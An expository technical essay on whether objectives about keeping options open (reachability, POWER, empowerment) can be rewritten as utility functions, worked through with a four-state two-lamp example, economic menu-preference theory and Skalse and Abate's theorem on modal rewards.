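# Whether rewriting option-value objectives as utility functions preserves their simplicity and learnability

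## Objectives about what remains possible, and utility functions

An option-value objective scores a state by what an agent could reach or achieve from it, whether or not the agent ever does so. Examples include always being able to return to where you started and preferring places with many exits. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would say is better to own than not, even on a day when they have no bottle to open.

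A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent with one tries to maximize the expected number. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward, normally requires goals in this numerical form. People who want an agent to keep its options open therefore express this goal as a utility function over states, whole histories, or states with extra information attached. The rewritten objective often has the same best policy as the original, but this does not guarantee that it is as short to write down, takes as little computation, or is as easy to learn. Nor does it determine how a system trained on the rewritten objective will behave in a new environment.

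### States, actions and the map

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent chooses an action in its current state, and the environment moves to a next state. The transition function ("the map" for short) gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the Markov assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

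A reward function gives a number for each action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that makes the expected sum of rewards largest. Where the process has no fixed end, the sum usually includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes another interpretation of γ, in which the agent has an independent probability 1 − γ of dying at each step, meaning that it moves permanently to a state without reward. With γ = 0.9, this risk is one in ten per step. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward, and its optimal value is its value under the best policy.

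A history is the sequence of states (or observations) and actions that actually occurred. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to preferences over histories and lotteries among histories. The theorem has four conditions. The preferences must compare every pair of lotteries. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. Mixing the same third lottery into two lotteries must never reverse the preference between them. Whenever B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on histories whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order.

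Summed reward is a special case. It needs a fifth condition, on how much putting one more step in front of two histories shrinks the difference between them. Under that condition the utility of a history splits into a reward for its first step t and the discounted utility of the rest, h:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment. A goal ranks histories, and the environment only limits which histories can occur. Option-value objectives don't fit this division well, because what an agent could do from a state depends on the environment.

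### Arriving, and being able to arrive

An agent meets a reach objective by arriving at a target, but to remain able to arrive, it only has to keep a route open. The leading example in Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) is an instruction to remain able to return to the start, which they stress does not tell the agent to go back. They compare this distinction to the one between "nothing does travel faster than light" and "nothing can travel faster than light", where the second claim is stronger. Logicians who specify computer systems draw a similar distinction, using linear temporal logic to state what in fact occurs and computation tree logic when they also need to state that some continuation is possible.

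An agent can return to the start without staying able to return, and it can stay able to return without doing so. The first happens if it walks back to the start and then jumps into a pit. The second happens if it stands beside an open door all day and never goes through.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, using the example of a hiker who can climb to a peak and stay there with every trail open, or pick a trail and walk down it. They use "potential empowerment" for the control an agent could have from a state and "effective empowerment" for the control its policy actually exerts. Researchers sometimes conflate the two. Ji and colleagues point out that some skill-learning algorithms described in terms of empowerment maximize only effective empowerment, so an agent trained with them acts like the hiker who walks down a trail.

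Skalse and Abate give a reason to base an objective on what an agent could do, even if only what happens matters in the end. Their example is an agent that trains in a simulator and then works in the real world. If the simulator understates some danger, telling the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state might work better than telling it to avoid only the unsafe states themselves, because it leaves a margin. Researchers who study side effects have a similar motive. They want an agent to do its task without closing off other possibilities, and without anyone having to list everything it might break.

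### Four measures of option value

The simplest measure is the ability to return to the start. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ below 1, a distant y scores lower than a near one. With γ = 1 the formula reduces to the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting to y, and in a world without chance that is simply 1 or 0. Putting the starting state in place of y gives a yes-or-no test. It is a blunt one. Krakovna and colleagues object that an agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so once the first vase is gone the test gives no reason to spare the others.

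Counting the reachable states repairs some of this:

count(s) = the number of states y with reach(s, y) > 0.

Every further broken vase now removes from the count all the states in which that vase is whole. Krakovna and colleagues use a similar measure, the average loss of reachability over all states compared with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. In one of their test environments, an agent has to move a box to get past it. Pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, whereas pushing it sideways loses fewer states. The average loss is therefore smaller for the sideways push, while the yes-or-no test gives the same result for both. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) find in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that all measures of this family still have a fault, because they count a state that the agent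 can only pass through as much as a state where it can stay.

Turner and colleagues propose to average over goals instead. Take a probability distribution over reward functions R, and let V(s, R) be the optimal value of s under R. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, R) − R(s)],

with the expectation over the distribution of reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for being in s at the outset, over which the agent has no control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A dead end then has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay, or can leave for one other state and stay there, has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the agent can visit the other state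 but has to come straight back, the figure lies in between, about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because the agent can enjoy the better state only every other step.

All these figures depend on the distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal under consideration is to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. The phrase "many goals" therefore hides a choice of distribution, which whoever uses the measure has to make.

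Empowerment, the last of the four, comes from information theory. Salge and colleagues treat the agent's next n actions, A, as the input of a communication channel and the state that follows them, S′, as the output. (Strictly, the output is what the agent's sensors register of that state.) The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about S′, on average. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel, the most information that any way of choosing the actions could send through it:

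empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

The distribution p(a) that attains this maximum need not be related to how the agent behaves, since it is used only to calculate what the agent could do. In a world without chance, every action sequence has one outcome, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options the agent has, counted as the states it can be in after n steps. Ji and colleagues use a variant in which the inputs are reactive skills, which are fixed policies that respond to what happens along the way, and the discount factor sets the time horizon.

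Turner and colleagues object to the free choice of n in the original definition. They show a small environment where a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows.

The measures can also disagree about which state is better. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which the agent can reliably enter either of two absorbing states (states it can never leave) with a state that offers three, where an attempt at one sometimes lands in another. Suppose an attempt at one of the three succeeds with probability 0.8 and lands in each of the others with probability 0.1. Empowerment is then higher for the reliable pair, at 1 bit compared with about 0.66 bits for the unreliable three. POWER with uniform rewards is slightly higher for the three, at 0.675 compared with 0.667 for the pair. An agent that maximizes empowerment and an agent that maximizes POWER would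 therefore prefer different states, although both could fairly be described as keeping their options open. Ji and colleagues do prove that, with finitely many states and rewards that favour none of them, empowerment gives a lower bound on how well the agent can adapt to a reward it learns later, but a lower bound does not determine which of two states is better.

### The two-lamp world

A world of four states shows how such objectives depend on the map. From the start S, an agent moves either to a pit P, which holds a lamp, or to a corridor A. The corridor leads back to S or on to a second lamp, L. The agent may also stay where it is at either lamp. After two steps, it gets +1 if its final state has a lamp, and −1 if no route of any length leads from that state back to S. This adapts an example from Skalse and Abate that gives 1 for reaching a goal state and −1 for ever entering a state from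 which the agent cannot reach the initial state. The version here scores only the final state.

The world has one of two maps. In map 1, the pit has no exit, and L connects back to A. In map 2, the pit has a ladder to S, and the door at L locks behind the agent.

| Final state | Score in map 1 | Score in map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 |

The best policy in map 1 is to go through the corridor to L. In map 2 it is to climb down to P and stay there.

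The −1 depends only on the yes-or-no test, but the other three measures lead to the same conclusion about the two lamps. The POWER figures below assume γ = 0.9 and four equally likely goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in one particular state. The empowerment figures use n = 2. The count includes the state the agent is already in.

| Measure | P, map 1 | L, map 1 | P, map 2 | L, map 2 |
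|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can return to S | no | yes | yes | no |
| Reachable states | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

Changing the map swaps the two lamps in every row, but the history in which the agent goes from S to A to L contains the same states and actions in both maps. This history ranks above going to P and staying there in map 1, and below it in map 2, so no utility function that depends only on these histories can rank them correctly in both maps. Skalse and Abate generalize this result into a theorem.

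A utility function for map 1 is easy to find. It assigns 1 to ending at L and 0 to ending anywhere else. This matches the original score on every ending that can occur, and it does not refer to returning. An agent that maximizes it correctly goes to L in map 1, but it also goes to L in map 2, where the door locks behind it.

Sharing a best policy is a weak form of agreement between two objectives. Skalse and Abate note that any policy with one fixed action for each state is optimal under some reward function. They also note that the optimum is often impossible to find in complex environments, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. A utility function could give the same optimal policy as an option-value objective but rank the other policies differently.

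## Four ways to write option value as a utility function

The utility function that assigns 1 to ending at L and 0 to ending anywhere else was calculated from map 1 but doesn't include the map. A designer could instead keep the calculation and supply the map each time, replace the calculation with a task for the agent to do later, or reward the agent for copying a policy that somebody has already worked out. All four methods give the agent a number to maximize. They differ mainly in how facts about ladders and doors affect that number.

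### A fixed table

To build a fixed-table translation, a designer uses one map to score every state and keeps the scores. In the two-lamp world, the only real work is finding the states from which the agent can get back to S. The designer starts with a set that contains only S, adds every state that has an action leading into the set, and repeats this until a round adds no new states.

In map 1, the first round adds A, because the corridor leads back to S. The second round adds L, which connects back to A. The pit has no exit, so P never joins, and the set stops growing at S, A and L. Each possible final state then gets 1 if it has a lamp, minus 1 if it lies outside the set:

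U(P) = 1 − 1 = 0  
U(L) = 1 − 0 = 1  
U(S) = 0 − 0 = 0

The table needs no entry for A, because the agent can't be there after exactly two steps. In map 2, the first round adds A and P, since the pit now has a ladder to S. The second round adds nothing, so L is never added, and the table for map 2 is P = 1, L = 0, S = 0. An agent that has only the three numbers from map 1 can't tell that they are out of date.

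The same recipe works for any objective of this kind. Skalse and Abate write such an objective as a reward R(s, a, τ), which depends on the state s, the action a and the map τ. Fixing τ leaves an ordinary reward function of the state and action alone. They think this is of little practical use. Expressing "always be able to return to the start" would require a list of every state from which the agent can reach the start, and much of the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks in environments that nobody has described in advance. The objection is strongest when a person has to make the list by hand. A program could run the rounds above on a very large map, but it would still need the map, and any mistake in the map could end up in the table.

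### Passing in the map

A map-dependent translation leaves the calculation in place and takes the map as an argument:

U(s, map) = lamp(s) − stuck(s, map)

The first term is 1 if s has a lamp and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the map contains no route from s to S and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the right scores in both maps because it is the original scoring rule with the map added as an argument.

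Extended states, which include the map, provide the best reply to the reasonable objection that this only renames the objective. "L in map 1" and "L in map 2" become different states, so the world has eight states and U is a plain table over them. The agent's actions never change the map part. Everything that holds for ordinary reward functions also holds for U. The table is this small only because there are just two maps. Four states with two actions each allow 4⁸ = 65,536 different maps even when transitions are deterministic, so in practice a designer would calculate U's values as needed instead of storing them.

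The map-dependent version works as a translation if the aim is to give the agent a number whose expected value it can maximize. It fails if the aim is to score only what happens, because the term "stuck" still refers to what the agent could do. It also loses the separation between goal and environment in Bowling and colleagues' definition.

A designer has some freedom in deciding what belongs to the state and what belongs to the map. A designer who knows that the ladder and the door might vary can include them in the state, and then a single fixed table covers both cases. That table is still tied to one map, although a larger one, and it would be wrong if the pit had a tunnel that the designer hadn't thought of.

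The score also depends on whose map goes into the formula. Skalse and Abate use the true transition function, but a working agent usually has only a model of it. Suppose the world follows map 2 while the agent's model is map 1. The agent calculates a score of 1 for L and goes there, and the door locks behind it. If a supervisor scores the result with the true map, the agent gets 0, which gives it a reason to correct its model. If the score comes from the agent's own model, it stays at 1 until the agent tries the door, so the agent does better by not trying it.

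### A later test

A later-test translation needs no map in the utility function, because the agent has to show that it can return. After step two, the agent loses 1 and somebody asks it to go to S. It gets 1 back if it arrives. The test lasts two more steps, so the histories now have four steps, and the utility of such a history is

U = lamp(state after step two) − 1 + returned.

The last term is 1 if the agent is at S at any time from the end of step two onward, and 0 otherwise. An agent that does its best in the test gets these scores:

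| State after step two | Test in map 1 | Score | Test in map 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | cannot leave | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | climbs to S | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |
| L | walks to A, then S | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | cannot leave | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| S | is already there | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 | is already there | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 |

All six scores match the original ones, and the same utility function produces them in both maps. No utility function over two-step histories could do this, but the longer histories differ between the maps. In map 1 the agent goes on from L to A and S, and in map 2 it is still at L when the test ends. The utility function needs no separate information about the door, because the history records whether the agent's attempt to leave L succeeded.

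The subtraction of 1 happens in every history, so it has no effect on how the agent ranks them. It only makes the numbers equal to the original scores. What remains is a payment for the lamp and a payment for arriving at S, and the second is an ordinary reach objective. An agent that plans ahead will still take care to keep a route open during the first two steps, because it needs the route later. If it does its best in a long enough test, its expected score for ending step two in state s is

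lamp(s) − 1 + (the highest probability, over all policies, of getting from s to S).

The agent needs a little more information than before. In map 1, an agent in the corridor should go on to L before the test and back to S during it, so its state has to include whether the test has begun. If the test could have one of several goals, the state has to include the goal as well.

### Menus and future tastes

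Economists used the idea behind the later test long before researchers applied it to artificial agents. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu of options now and pick one item from it later, like someone who chooses a restaurant now but orders on arrival. People have a preference for flexibility if they always consider a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.

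Someone who already knows what they will want has no reason to care about the rest of the menu. If they will want steak, a menu with steak and salad is exactly as good as a menu with only steak. Somebody who strictly prefers the longer menu both to steak alone and to salad alone must therefore be unsure about their future taste. Kreps proves that this interpretation is available for a wide class of preferences over finite menus. Besides the preference for flexibility, it needs the condition that items which add nothing to a menu also add nothing after the menu grows. The value of a menu x is then

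V(x) = Σₛ max over b in x of U(b, s),

where each s is a possible future taste and U(b, s) is how much a person with taste s likes item b. For every taste, the formula takes the best item on the menu and adds up the results. Dividing by the number of tastes turns the sum into the expected value of the meal when all tastes are equally likely.

Counting options is a simple case, with one taste for each option. Taste i gives 1 to option i and 0 to every other option, so it contributes 1 if option i is on the menu and 0 if it isn't. V(x) is therefore the number of options on the menu. With three options, a menu that contains the first and third gets 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

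At least n tastes are needed. If longer menus are always better, removing any one option from the full menu must lower the menu's value. Each option must therefore be the strict favourite under some taste, and each taste can have only one strict favourite.

Counting reachable states works the same way when the menu is the set of states the agent can reach and each taste is a goal that someone might later give it. From L in map 1, the agent can satisfy all four goals of the form "go to this state", and from P it can satisfy only one. Its chance of achieving a randomly drawn goal is therefore 4/4 at L and 1/4 at P. The original two-lamp objective uses only one taste, the wish to be at S.

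The tastes behind a ranking of menus are not unique, however. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give two sets of three tastes that both rank menus by length:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

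The s tastes are those in the counting example with 1 added to every entry. Under them, menus of one, two and three options have values 4, 5 and 6. Under the t tastes, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets rank the menus in the same order, although they have no taste in common, so someone who sees only that an agent prefers longer menus can't tell which future goals to attribute to it.

Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by letting menus contain lotteries. For example, a menu might contain option 1 and a lottery with even chances of options 2 and 3. Under the s tastes, adding a lottery with even chances of options 1 and 2 leaves the menu's value at 5. Under the t tastes, it raises the value from 4.5 to 5, because a person with taste t₂ likes the new lottery best. The two sets of tastes now predict different observable choices. In general, once menus contain lotteries and every future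 taste ranks lotteries by expected utility, the set of tastes is essentially unique. This representation exists under the seemingly mild condition that the person does not care about being allowed to randomize among the items on a menu.

In a world with chance, most of an agent's actions are lotteries over next states, so two later tests that agree on every menu of certain outcomes can still lead to different behaviour. Empowerment, for example, is 0, 1 and 1.585 bits for one, two and three options when there is no chance. Tastes with the same pattern as the t tastes reproduce these values exactly if the favourite counts 1, the second choice 0.415 and the last choice 0, and 1.415 is subtracted from the total. A later test could therefore replace empowerment as well as the plain count, but it would have to give partial credit for second-best outcomes.

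People sometimes want fewer options, for example to avoid temptation or to make it impossible to back out of a deal. Dekel and colleagues drop the assumption that more options are always better, and their representation then includes tastes that count against a menu. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) also obtains a representation that adds up over tastes after relaxing both main conditions of Kreps's theorem, without using lotteries.

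Tastes that lower a menu's value are harder to turn into a later test. Suppose a designer wants the agent to be unable to leave a room, and subtracts 1 from its utility if it leaves when asked. An agent that maximizes this utility will stay in the room during the test whether or not the door is locked. To find out whether leaving is possible, the designer needs someone in the room who is trying to leave and doesn't lose utility by succeeding.

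### Rewards for possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn the later test into a reward that a designer can add to an agent's ordinary task. Their reasoning is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. If the agent has broken a vase, it can't later put flowers in it. They therefore treat the current task as the first of two, where the second is unknown and begins in whatever state the agent has left behind. The additional reward in state s is

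r(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ].

F(i) is the probability that the second task will be task i. Each task is to reach a particular goal state, and Krakovna and colleagues make all states equally likely as goals. Vᵢ(s) is the discounted reachability of task i's goal from s, where N is again the number of steps to get there. The number β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one.

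D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s. Otherwise it is 1 − γ, the probability at each step that the current task stops and the second one begins. An agent that stayed in s forever would collect a total of β times the average of the Vᵢ, because the weights (1 − γ), γ(1 − γ), γ²(1 − γ) and so on add up to 1.

In the two-lamp world with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, suppose the current task ends after step two. From L in map 1, the four goals are 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps away, so the reward is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/4 ≈ 0.86. From P it is 0.25, because the only reachable goal is P itself. In map 2, the reward is 0.25 from L and about 0.86 from P. If the only possible future task is to go back to the starting state, the formula becomes a reward for being able to return. Apart from the discounting, this is the objective in the two-lamp world.

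The formula describes a later test, but the agent doesn't take one. The algorithm of Krakovna and colleagues draws a future task, simulates the best policy for it from the current state up to a maximum number of steps, and records a discounted reward if the simulated agent reaches the goal. It averages the results over several draws and gives the agent that average as a reward. This requires a model of the environment or learned estimates in its place. In this form the future-task reward is a map-dependent translation, and the later test serves to justify the size of the reward. The information about the map enters the history only if a test takes place.

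Simulation is more practical than real tests because it can try every goal from the same state. A single history can contain only one real test at a time, and an agent that goes down into the pit in map 1 to satisfy one goal can't then show that it could have satisfied another. If one goal is drawn at random, the expected score equals the average over all goals, but estimating that average from real tests would still take many runs.

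The reward also creates an unwanted incentive, which Krakovna and colleagues call an interference incentive. If a person is about to eat a meal, the agent gains by taking the food away, because eating it would make every later task that involves the meal impossible. In deterministic worlds, they remove this incentive by comparing the agent with an imaginary second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, for the same number of steps. The value of a future task becomes E[γᴹ], where M is the larger of the two agents' distances to the goal. If the default policy would also have lost the meal, the agent gets no reward for saving it.

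This repair makes a real test harder to arrange. The second agent's position depends on what would have happened under another policy, which cannot be determined from any history of the first agent alone. A real test would need a second copy of the environment.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, use a more general reward, in which the future values may belong to other agents who use the environment next. The acting agent receives the average of these values when it finishes. They point out that an agent could avoid a bad result by never finishing. They prove that never finishing can't be optimal if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish from any state. The problem can't arise in the two-lamp world, because the test begins after step two whatever the agent does.

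Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also consider rewarding the agent with the lowest future value instead of the average. With four undiscounted goals, this reward is 1 at L in map 1 and 0 at P. It protects the worst-off future user, but once one goal has become impossible, the agent gains nothing by preserving the other three.

### Chance, delay and failed tests

The later test agrees with the original objective in the two-lamp world partly because nothing there happens by chance. Suppose the door at L in map 2 opens at the first push with probability p, and otherwise jams for good. The original objective depends only on whether a route back is possible, so it gives L a score of 1 whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. The later test gives 1 − 1 + p = p, which is the probability of returning.

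No other choice of utility for these histories would remove the difference. Compare going to L and pushing the door with a coin toss between staying at P, which scores 1, and returning to S, which scores 0, so that the toss is worth 0.5. The original objective ranks going to L above the coin toss whenever p is greater than zero, and below it when p is zero. The expected utility of going to L changes smoothly with p, so if the coin toss is better by some margin at p = 0, it is also better when p is very small. Using the probability therefore changes the objective, though it is probably the more useful quantity in most applications, since few people would feel able to get home if the chance were one in a million.

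If the agent can keep pushing the door, with the same chance of success each time, it gets out with probability 1 in a test without a time limit. In a test that allows ten pushes at p = 0.1, it gets out with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The length of the test also matters in a world without chance. In map 1, a one-step test would be too short for the agent to return from L, so all three final states would score 0. In such a world, a test with one step fewer than the number of states is always long enough, because a shortest route never visits a state twice.

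Discounting causes a similar problem. With γ = 0.9 during the test, L in map 1 gets 0.81 and P in map 2 gets 0.9, although the original objective gives both 1. The best policies in the two-lamp world stay the same. In a larger world, a return journey of 44 steps would be worth less than 0.01 even if it always succeeded, so the agent would almost ignore it.

The later test also scores what the agent does, whereas the original objective scores what it could have done. An agent that goes to L in map 1 and stays there when asked to return scores 0 in the test, but 1 under the original objective, because the door was open the whole time. The two scores agree only if the agent does as well as possible once the test begins. If it has learned to reach L but not to find its way back, ending at L and ending at P both score 0, so the utility does not favor L, the lamp it could have left. Krakovna and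 colleagues' formula avoids this problem by assuming the best policy for every future task, but then somebody has to know or estimate what that policy would achieve.

Economists face the same gap between the future choices that a preference over menus implies and the choices people make later. Ahn and Sarver study both kinds of choice together and work out when a person correctly anticipates their later choices and when they completely overlook some tastes they turn out to have.

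### Copying a policy

The last method begins after someone has already solved the problem. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which starts from the observation that any behaviour maximizes expected utility under some utility function. Even a creature that only twitches does so. Others had made the observation before him. Shah's construction takes any policy and defines

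U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards over a fixed number of steps follows the policy exactly. To use this for option value, a designer finds the best policy under the original objective, then rewards the agent for copying it. In map 1, the best policy is to enter the corridor and go on to L. An agent that does both gets 2. One that enters the corridor and turns back gets 1. One that goes into the pit also gets 1, because staying is the only action the policy could prescribe there. Each total is 1 higher than the original score, so the two objectives happen to rank everything the same way in this map.

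In map 2 the agreement breaks down. The best policy is to go down to P and stay, but Shah's formula also needs to know what the policy would do in the corridor, where it never goes. Both possible instructions are compatible with an optimal policy:

| Path in map 2 | Original score | Copying total if the instruction is "turn back" | Copying total if the instruction is "go on to L" |
|---|---|---|---|
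| S, P, P | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| S, P, S | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S, A, S | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S, A, L | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original objective ranks the three worse paths equally, but the copying utility ranks them in an order that depends on an instruction the optimal policy never uses.

The construction needs a small change when histories can differ in length. Suppose the policy tells the agent to leave through an exit that ends the episode. Leaving earns 1, but ignoring this instruction once and then obeying the next five earns 5, so the agent has a reason to disobey. The designer can prevent this by giving no reward after the agent first departs from the policy. In map 1, this change lowers the total for going into the pit from 1 to 0 and leaves the total for turning back in the corridor at 1. The original objective scores these two paths equally, so the utility function no longer matches it exactly in that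 map.

A utility function that copies the best policy for map 1 sends the agent to L in map 2 as well. No policy that depends only on the history can do better, because the history at the first step is the same in both maps. If a sign at S showed which map the agent was in, the history would include the sign, and a policy could choose the corridor in map 1 and the pit in map 2. A single utility function that copied this policy would lead the agent to the right lamp in both maps.

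With the repair in place, the agent doesn't need to plan, because it can take whichever action currently scores 1. Whoever wrote the policy had to find out which lamp allowed a return, and the utility function contains the answer only as a list of approved actions. A policy of twitching would give a utility function of the same form, which is why critics say this kind of translation makes the idea of a utility function empty.

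## When two objectives count as equivalent

In map 1, a fixed table and a policy-copying utility both send the agent to L, just as the original objective does. The table also matches the original on every suboptimal policy, but the policy-copying utility may not. In map 2, both send the agent to the wrong lamp. Whether a translation counts as equivalent therefore depends on whether the objectives must share only their best policies or rank all policies alike, and on whether they must do so in one map or in every map.

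### Best policies and full rankings

A designer could define a task by the policy they want and accept any reward function that makes this policy optimal. Skalse and Abate consider this definition too easy to satisfy, since any policy with one fixed action per state is optimal for some reward function. They also work out which sets of policies can be the optimal policies of a reward function. If a designer approves one or more actions in each state, then gives a reward of 0 for approved actions and −1 for all others, the optimal policies are those that never take an unapproved action. Every reward function's optimal policies form a set of this kind.

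Some tasks therefore can't be expressed as reward functions. One is "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so an agent that zigzags is optimal too. Nor can a reward function make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if that policy is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

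Skalse and Abate require the two objectives to rank all policies the same way, mainly because learners seldom find the optimal policy, for example in robotics. Suppose a designer working with map 1 writes the table L = 1, P = 0.9, S = 0. The table's best policy is the right one, but suppose an agent has learned only two imperfect policies. One goes into the pit and stays there. The other sets out for L but turns back in the corridor half the time, so it ends at L or S with equal probability.

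| Policy in map 1 | Original score | Score from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Go into the pit | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reach L half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent will choose the pit. To rank all policies correctly in map 1, the table has to give P and S the same number and L a higher one. A policy's rank then depends only on how likely it is to end at L, as under the original objective.

Bowling and colleagues question defining goals by behaviour, even by a ranking of policies. If the goal already contains the policy, the agent has little left to compute beyond carrying it out or expressing it in a different form. They instead start from preferences over histories and derive the ranking of policies from those. One policy is at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good as the other's at every length from some point onward. Two policies that produce the same histories with the same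 probabilities must therefore rank equally.

### Modal rewards and Theorem 3

Skalse and Abate call "you should always be able to return to the start state" a modal task. Philosophers use "modal" for facts about what must be, could be or can't be the case. For example, it is a modal fact that the Eiffel Tower, which is brown, could have been green. The reward for a modal task is the function R(s, a, τ) that takes the map as an argument. Skalse and Abate call it a modal reward function and put no limit on how it depends on the map. The two-lamp objective has this form if the state includes a count of the steps so far and every reward is 0 except the one after step two.

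An ordinary reward is contingently equivalent to a modal reward, given a particular map, if both rank all policies alike under that map. It is robustly equivalent if both rank all policies alike under every map. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 has two halves:

1. For any modal reward and any map, some ordinary reward is contingently equivalent to the modal one.
2. Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to it.

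The fixed-table translation proves the first half because it gives the same numbers, and therefore the same ranking, as the modal reward in its own map.

Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as vacuous if a single ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way the modal reward does under every map. Such an ordinary reward is, by definition, robustly equivalent to the modal reward, so the second half of the theorem amounts to the claim that unless some ordinary reward is robustly equivalent, none is. Skalse and Abate themselves call the theorem straightforward and its second half immediate from the definition. The harder step is showing that a particular objective is not vacuous, and the theorem doesn't do this for any objective, including the ability to return to the start.

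A reward can depend on the map without changing how policies rank. If a designer multiplies every reward by the number of states the agent can reach from S, the rewards change from map to map, but the ranking of policies on each map is the same as before.

A bonus for changes in option value is a less obvious example. Let Φ(s) be 1 if the agent can return to S from s, and 0 otherwise. At each step, the agent gets

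γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Every policy gets the same total from this reward, even though it looks like a reward for keeping the way back open. Suppose an agent acts in map 1 forever, with γ = 0.9. If it jumps into the pit, it gets 0 − 1 = −1 at the first step and 0 afterward, for a total of −1. If it walks back and forth between S and the corridor, it gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. The totals match because, after discounting, the first term of each step cancels the second term of the next, leaving only −Φ(S).

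Researchers call a bonus of this form potential shaping, and Skalse and Abate list it among the changes that don't affect the ranking. With a time limit, however, the bonus can change the ranking. If the agent stops after two steps, 0.81 · Φ(final state) is left over as well, so the bonus favours policies that end where the agent can return.

### Why no fixed utility fits both maps

The two-lamp objective is not vacuous. The sequences S, P, P and S, A, L can both occur in both maps, with the same actions, but the objective ranks them in opposite orders in the two maps. A single table of utilities for final states can't represent this, because it would need U(L) > U(P) in map 1 and U(P) > U(L) in map 2. A utility function that also considers the actions or the order of the visits fails too, because it still gives each sequence the same number in both maps.

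The two-lamp result is stronger than the second half of Theorem 3 in two ways. It covers every function of the two-step history, whereas the theorem is about rewards for single steps. Also, the theorem shows only that the full rankings can't match, but in the two-lamp world even the best policies can't match in both maps, because each of the two sequences is the unique best in one of them.

The same method works for other objectives. An objective is not vacuous if it ranks two policies in opposite orders in two different maps, even though each policy produces the same histories in both maps.

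An agent that uses the table for map 1 in map 2 ends at L with a true score of 0, the lowest possible in that map. It could have scored 1 by staying in the pit. More training on the same table wouldn't help, because the agent already gets the table's maximum of 1. If map 2 comes up with probability q, the agent averages 1 − q, whereas an agent that knew the map would average 1.

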